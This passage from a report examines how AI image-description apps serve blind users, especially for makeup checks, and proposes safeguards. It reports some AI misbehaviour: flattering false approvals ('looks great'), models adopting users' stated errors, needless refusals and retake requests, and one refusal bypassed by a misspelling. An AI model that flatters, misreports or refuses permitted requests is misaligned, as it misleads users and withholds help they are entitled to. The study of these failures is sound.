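People kept using these apps despite the errors because they valued what the apps let them do. One woman in *Beyond Visual Perception* said follow-up questions let her work out what was in an image independently, which she couldn't do before. Other participants used Be My AI to find dropped earbuds and a hair tie. One was glad to learn about things around him he hadn't known were there, and another used it on walks to find out what her dog was doing.

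Lucy Edwards, a blind content creator who teaches blind people to do their makeup, described a more personal benefit: AI could tell her what she had looked like next to her husband on her wedding day. She also said it felt as if AI was "pretending to be my mirror", according to TechRepublic. A friend could also have described the wedding photo, but with an app she can return to it whenever she likes and ask as many questions as she wants.

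Many users also value being able to ask for help less often. Before she used AI, one participant in *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* often sent photos of herself to her mother or a friend to check that nothing embarrassing was in the background. Dey and colleagues found that people asked family and friends for less routine help and turned to them when a task needed a person. However, a relative can look again when asked, say when they are unsure and take responsibility for a mistake.

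AI gave some users more privacy from the people around them. They used it to interpret pregnancy tests and mammograms, even though it wasn't always accurate. One man no longer had to hand his phone to a stranger to get directions. Without AI, these users often had to tell someone something personal or go without an answer.

The privacy of an AI description depends on what happens to the photo. In the AFB survey, 60% of people who used AI descriptions preferred AI to a human reader for sensitive material if the tool neither saved nor shared the image. If the tool shared the image with a technology company, only 17% of disabled users preferred AI. One man interviewed for *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* wouldn't let AI process a photo he took at an expensive restaurant on a friend's birthday, because he feared he could lose his disability benefits.

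These benefits are also self-reported, but users can judge some of them better. For example, a woman knows whether she had to call her sister for help, even though she may not know whether the app's answer was as good as her sister's would have been.

### Errors that nobody reports

People can't report errors they never discovered. The AFB figure of 21% is the share of blind users who knew of at least one harmful mistake, and doesn't measure how many users were harmed or how many descriptions were wrong. Hong and Kacorri's participants missed about half of an app's errors even when asked to look for them, so people probably miss many more in everyday life.

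The survey probably understates harm more for blind users than for sighted ones, because sighted users can catch mistakes by looking. The true gap may therefore be wider than 21% against 9%. But the question covered anything that made life harder, so a "yes" could mean a dangerous dose or five wasted minutes. Respondents also reported only whether this had ever happened, not how often or how recently.

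Published stories probably make errors seem easier to catch than they are. A participant in *Misfitting With AI* remembered an app calling their cat a rattlesnake, and the survey participant remembered the instruction to chew tablets from a tube. People remember such answers because they are ridiculous. A wrong but believable answer usually goes unnoticed, and even when someone discovers it, it makes a poor anecdote.

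The survey also included only people who were using AI, so it would have missed anyone who stopped after a serious mistake. It could therefore understate the harm among everyone who has tried the apps. At least 72% of the full sample had a bachelor's degree or higher, and 79% were white and non-Hispanic. The results may not apply to blind people with less education or to those whose first language isn't English. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* reported particular trouble with Arabic, Korean and Khmer, and one found that Seeing AI often failed to recognise products from a Mexican grocery shop.

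## Proposed safeguards, from better photos to human confirmation

Users rarely find out that an approval was wrong, so a safeguard has to work before they act on the approval. The woman whose photo cut off her chin needed the app to ask for another photo, tell her that it hadn't checked her chin, or pass her question to a person. Some products already do some of these things. But most of the support for these safeguards comes from users' requests and researchers' recommendations, not from trials showing that they make makeup checks more reliable.

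### Getting the whole face into a usable photo

Several products already help users aim the camera. Estée Lauder's app plays a sound when it finds a face, and Google's Guided Vision can tell the user to pan, tilt or step back. Be My AI offered little or no guidance when Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied versions 6.0 to 6.3.

In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, Hanuschock and Silverman found that blind users' most common suggestions for improving AI descriptions were about accessibility, particularly a better way to take pictures without sight. Sighted users more often wanted changes to the descriptions themselves, such as more emotion or storytelling.

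The wording of the guidance matters too. One participant in the VisionPal diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues wanted the app to ask what he was interested in, then keep correcting his aim until it was centred. Two others wanted an app to tell them when a receipt was upside down and whether to move the phone or the paper. "Move down" is similarly ambiguous when taking a selfie, because it could mean lowering the phone or the chin, which change the picture differently.

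The best evidence on makeup is Ishikiriyama's lipstick trial, in which sounds and vibrations guided all 11 participants to a usable selfie. Some participants still had their heads turned far enough to hide a small flaw.

Even a well-aimed photo shows the skin in front of the ears less clearly, because it curves away from the camera. Curved surfaces also cause trouble for reading apps. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite earlier research in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reading aid, recognised every word in print such as magazines but only 13% of the words on surfaces like pill bottles. A makeup app could ask for one photo from the front and one from each side, though that would triple the work of taking pictures.

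Lighting is difficult for an app to check. One totally blind survey participant complained that apps always told her there wasn't enough light when she was sure there should be, and wanted the phone's torch to come on automatically. That would help with a medicine label, but on most phones the torch is next to the rear camera, so it can't light a selfie taken with the front one. A simple brightness check could also approve the light from a warm bathroom bulb that hides the difference in colour between a woman's foundation and her neck. An app would be more useful if it told her that the left side of her face was in shadow and asked her to turn towards the light.

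Smart glasses would leave her hands free, which matters when she has foundation on her fingers. The Express Tribune (2026) describes EchoVision, a pair that the California startup Agiga developed with blind users. Agiga says its 110-degree camera captures 50% more than other smart glasses do, so the wearer has to turn her head less. But the camera points away from her face, so she would need a mirror. The frames would also cover some of her eye makeup, and a wider view leaves fewer pixels for her face unless the camera has a higher resolution.

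### Rewriting "looks great"

Suppose that she has left a strip of bare skin by her left ear and takes a photo that cuts off her chin. She asks whether her foundation is even, and the app replies, "Your foundation looks great!" A better answer would be:

> A strip about a finger wide in front of your left ear is paler and may need blending. Your forehead, nose and cheeks look even in this light. Your chin is outside the photo, so this check doesn't cover it. Lowering the phone by a hand's width would show it.

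The answer is 50 words and takes about 13 seconds to hear at an ordinary reading speed, compared with 40 seconds for the median Be My AI answer in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' diary study. It starts with the flaw in case she stops listening early. It names a place she can find by touch and gives her no reason to assume that her chin is fine.

Directions based on the user's body, such as "your left ear", are safer than directions based on the photo, such as "the left of the image". In an ordinary photo of someone facing the camera, the left of the image shows the right side of her face, but some phones mirror selfies. A user who guesses wrong could wipe good foundation off the other cheek. Participants in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study wanted directions relative to themselves instead of the picture frame.

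An app that reports on each region of the face can still be wrong. Estée Lauder's app already scans the face in sections and names places to fix, yet it approved Ingber's foundation when her nose and chin were bare. A detailed mistake may also be more convincing, since blind evaluators in Huh and colleagues' study said that detail raised their trust. If the chin is outside the frame, an invented "your chin is even" is worse than a general "looks great". An app could reduce this risk by using face-tracking software to detect which regions are visible and blocking any verdict on the others.

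A good answer also depends on the look the user wants. The app could ask her once whether she prefers natural or bold makeup, or compare the photo with a reference picture, as Lu's BlindSpot did. The app should also say which standard it used. "Heavier than in your reference photo" is more useful to her than "too heavy", because she may have wanted more blush that day.

### The nine "visual assistant" behaviours

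Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues call the ability to give this kind of help the "visual assistant" skill. They argue that models are much better at captioning pictures than at this, and they propose nine behaviours that would help models improve. The last column of the table applies each behaviour to a makeup check and isn't from their paper.

| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Example for makeup |
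|---|---|---|
| Neutral factual communication | Avoid emotional or subjective language unless the user asks for it | "The blush is darker on your right cheek" |
| Adaptive communication protocols | Agree early on length, vocabulary and signals | Ask whether she wants one sentence or a full report |
| Goal-oriented collaboration | Ask about the goal, confirm it and report what is relevant to it | Ask whether she wants a natural or a bold look |
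| Content quality guidance | Give specific directions for a better picture that don't require sight | "Lower the phone slowly until you hear a tone" |
| Comprehensive information provision | Give a best estimate with a caveat instead of leaving out anything uncertain | "Your jaw looks even, but it's partly in shadow" |
| Contextual self-awareness | Supplement the user's own abilities and adapt to her situation | Listen for spoken questions while her hands are busy |
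| Privacy protection | Warn about private details and help keep them out of the picture | "There's a letter with your address behind you" |
| Transparent uncertainty handling | State confidence and limits | "I'm only moderately sure that your cheeks match" |
| Graceful hand off | Refer the user elsewhere when the assistant lacks the expertise | Suggest asking a person about the foundation shade |

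The researchers drew most of the nine behaviours from both the diary study and earlier research, but took privacy protection and graceful hand-off only from earlier research. They haven't tested whether an app that follows all nine makes fewer mistakes or helps users catch more of them.

Some of the behaviours can conflict. An assistant that reports only what is relevant to the user's goal might not mention lipstick on her teeth when she asks about foundation, while one that describes every relevant detail could make the answer hard to find. For a makeup check, it would make sense to answer the question first and then briefly mention any obvious flaw elsewhere.

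In the researchers' example of expressing uncertainty, the assistant says it is "moderately confident" that a fruit is ripe and suggests checking its softness and smell, which the user can do without sight. A blind user can't confirm the colour of foundation by touch, so an honest answer may have to suggest taking another photo or asking a person.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that models lack these behaviours because the people who rate answers during training penalise "I am unsure", but the diary study didn't test this explanation.

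They suggest three changes to the apps. Model developers could train models on successful conversations between blind people and human assistants. App makers, who usually can't afford to train a model, could describe the behaviours they want in the model's instructions. Users could have detail and privacy settings that vary with the task.

Changing the instructions is probably the easiest option, and VisionPal would suit a test because it had no instructions about how to answer questions. The team could add the nine behaviours to its instructions and ask the same 549 answerable questions again. But the change may not work well, since in Karamolegkou and colleagues' tests, telling models to express uncertainty helped some only slightly and made others decline questions they could have answered.

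### Letting users steer the answers

Users can also try to shape the app's answers. In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues taught 11 blind participants five ways to do this with Be My AI. The last column again contains inferences about makeup.

| Technique | Example in the study | Likely effect on a makeup check |
|---|---|---|
| Binary feedback | "Helpful/Not helpful" | She can't rate an approval properly if she can't check it |
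| Asking for a style | "More/Less detail" | Makes the answer shorter, but may leave out a flaw |
| Stating the aim | Wanting to gain muscle, then asking if a food is a good choice | Tells the model what look she wants |
| Explaining what matters | Asking only about the soup box, not other items | Keeps the answer on foundation, but may hide lipstick on teeth |
| Describing the object | Looking for keys with a green, round keychain | May lead the model to report the makeup she described |

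Many participants used these techniques in their own lives, and invented new ones, to control the length of answers, direct the app to the details they needed and make its answers easier to trust. Steering was most common in professional contexts, and slightly more common in familiar surroundings than in unfamiliar ones.

Be My AI couldn't save any of these preferences. The researchers told participants to act as if it could, so the study shows what people would like to control but not whether saved preferences improve the answers. It also doesn't show that steering makes false reassurance less common, because participants judged for themselves whether an interaction had succeeded.

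For makeup, it is probably safer for users to describe their goal than the result. Saying "I want a natural look for an interview" gives the model a standard to judge the makeup against. If a user says "I've blended my blush so it looks natural," the model may agree even if that is wrong, because models in Islam and colleagues' tests often adopted a user's plainly stated mistake.

Training a model on users' ratings could reward false reassurance. If an app tells a blind user that her foundation is even and she doesn't discover the bare patch, she may press "helpful". Ratings would be more informative if she could change them later, after a friend had seen her face.

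Steering the AI also takes effort. Many VisionPal participants avoided starting a chat because they didn't want to prompt the AI several times or talk to their phones in public. They would miss a warning that appears only after a carefully worded follow-up question.

Participants in *Say It My Way* wanted to switch between short and long answers depending on how much time they had, get help aiming the camera, and verify answers when the stakes were high. Steering can't provide verification, because even a better-worded question gets its answer from the same model.

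### Marking doubtful answers and asking a person

An app could show how reliable each answer is, so that the user knows which ones to verify. Major commercial systems lack such cues, according to a review in *Biomedical Engineering Letters*. *Review finds visual assistive tools lack safety prioritization and reliability cues* (2026), a news report from December, adds that the systems lack "hazard interrupts", which would let urgent danger warnings override other output. The review proposes a framework in which the roles of the person and the device adapt to the task.

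The general warning in Be My Eyes' terms of service can't serve as such a cue, because it applies equally to correct and wrong answers. An unreliable cue would be little better. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a random number made people more doubtful without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Human confirmation is the best safeguard against flaws that AI models tend to miss, and some products already offer it. Be My AI has a button for calling a volunteer, and Aira lets users ask one of its trained interpreters to confirm an AI description. People who wear Meta's smart glasses can also ask a Be My Eyes volunteer to describe what the camera shows, according to The Express Tribune. None of the makeup studies measured how many false approvals these services catch.

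How the person checks probably matters. If an interpreter receives only the photo that cut off the user's chin, they can see that her chin is missing but can't check the makeup on it. Live video would let them ask her to tilt her head. They should also look at her face before they hear the app's verdict, because people sometimes accept a machine's reassurance and stop looking. It would also help if the interpreter knew makeup.

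Asking a sighted friend to check every approval would take a lot of time. In the worked example with invented numbers, the app passes 75 of 100 makeup jobs, and 12 of those have a flaw. A friend who is right 95% of the time would find about 11 of the 12, but the user would have to make 75 calls, or about seven for each flaw found. If only ten of those mornings mattered to her, she could make ten calls, and her friend would find one or two flaws.

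### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

An app maker builds on a model whose developer has its own rules about honesty. Be My AI, for example, sends its pictures to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave.

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in the February 2025 version. They include "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic", both "user level" rules, which a user can change, for example by asking for a role-play. "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline, the level that context can override most easily. It may be the most important of the three for a makeup check, because an app can wrongly approve a hidden chin without lying or flattering the user.

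In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic rules out even white lies told to be kind and asks Claude not to convey more confidence than it has. By this standard, an app should not tell a woman with blotchy foundation that her makeup "looks great" to spare her feelings.

Anthropic's constitution also says that Claude should never treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe, and that overcautious refusals have serious downsides. It also raises the concern that AI could encourage complacency and dependence. An answer that reports the visible flaw and says the chin isn't visible would meet these aims better than a refusal or a compliment.

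These documents set goals but don't guarantee behaviour. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's spec a "north star" and presents tests of how well models follow it. Models from both companies still often adopted users' wrong answers in Islam and colleagues' tests. Honesty rules also can't prevent unintended errors. A model that can't distinguish bare skin from foundation may follow every rule and still approve a bare patch.

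### Legal duties and official advice

The laws that apply to these apps mostly don't cover the accuracy of a makeup check. The US Assistive Technology Act, which Hanuschock and Silverman quote, covers technology intended to "increase, maintain, or improve the functional capabilities" of disabled people. A makeup checker seems to fit that definition, which doesn't set a standard of accuracy.

Consumer law is more relevant to advertising. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead customers about their products. A company that promised reliable foundation checks without evidence could face such action, but a single wrong answer from an app that warns about mistakes would make a much weaker case.

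The European Union's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A blind user who opens Be My AI already knows they are using AI. The Act also sets accuracy requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, but an ordinary makeup check doesn't appear to be one of them.

Privacy law can even block makeup checks, as the Illinois biometric law does for Be My AI users in that state. These users avoid false reassurance about their makeup only because the app gives them no answer.

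In an American Foundation for the Blind report, Hanuschock and Silverman offer more specific but nonbinding advice. They recommend using sounds or vibrations to help users take pictures. They also recommend setting realistic expectations of what a model can do, so that people don't rely on it too much in highly sensitive situations, such as those involving transport safety or medical information. They ask developers to employ disabled people as designers and testers, and not to censor descriptions without the user's consent.

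One survey participant proposed a stricter rule that would require companies to test automatic captions on people with different kinds of speech and publish the results. Captions that worked better for some speakers than for others would be disqualified until the company fixed them. A similar rule for makeup apps could require results for each skin tone, product and kind of lighting. Buyers could then find out whether an app catches bare patches on dark skin as often as on light skin.

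### Objections to more cautious apps

Frequent refusals could make an app useless. The size of this problem depends on how well the model recognises an unsuitable photo. Suppose that ten of a woman's 100 selfies don't show what she is asking about, and that the app checks each photo before answering. If the rates in He and Chen's benchmark applied to selfies, the results would be:

| Model | Needed requests for a new photo | Needless requests | Unsuitable photos missed |
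|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 21 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 56 | 0 |

She might tolerate 18 requests from GPT-5.4-mini, but probably not 66 from Claude Haiku 4.5. If she had trouble aiming and half her photos were unsuitable, GPT-5.4-mini would make about 45 necessary requests and only five unnecessary ones. So whether the same app seems fussy or helpful could depend on how many of a user's photos are unsuitable.

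Partial answers would reduce the burden of retaking photos. An app that can't assess a user's chin can still report on her cheeks, and she can decide whether to take another photo for the chin. One VisionPal participant wanted "best-effort estimates with caveats" about details such as emotion and eye colour, which the app wouldn't describe. Retakes can be embarrassing as well as slow, since another participant felt self-conscious framing photos in public queues.

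Refusing because a topic seems sensitive is much harder to defend. VisionPal gave one participant the full text of a letter about his salary but refused to read similar details for another. A third participant accidentally got past a restriction by misspelling his request. Refusals like these don't protect anyone from a wrong answer about makeup, and they may leave a user with no private way to ask.

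Warnings can also be patronising. Blind adults generally know that AI makes mistakes, and many have worked out their own ways to check it. A reminder after every answer treats them as if they didn't know. Like identical praise for everyone, it also carries no information, because it never varies. A specific warning, such as "Your left jaw is in shadow", tells the user something about this photo that she may not know.

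The most serious objection to human checks is that they make people ask for help, which they wanted the app to let them avoid. A woman who is tired of asking her sister about her makeup won't welcome advice to keep doing so. Privacy matters too. Hanuschock and Silverman report that a significant majority of disabled participants in the full survey considered it at least as important as the efficiency and independence that AI provides. But avoiding human helpers doesn't guarantee privacy, since the photo may still go to a technology company.

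These drawbacks are a good reason to make human confirmation optional. The app could offer it when a region remains unclear or when the user mentions an important occasion, and let her choose between a friend, a volunteer and a paid interpreter. It could also send only a close-up of her jaw, although the helper then couldn't compare the two sides of her face. But an app that offers a human check only when it detects a problem won't offer one when it is confident but wrong, so the button for requesting a check should always be available.

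Many VisionPal participants preferred neutral language, although some people want encouragement, especially when they are learning something difficult like winged eyeliner. One participant called the phrase "warm setting" manipulative. She wanted more information but didn't think an app should tell her how to feel.

Users could choose the app's tone without changing its verdict. For someone who likes encouragement, it might say, "Your left wing is straight, which is hard to do. The right one droops at the end, so lift the tip slightly." Someone who prefers neutral language could hear only that the left wing is straight and the right one droops.
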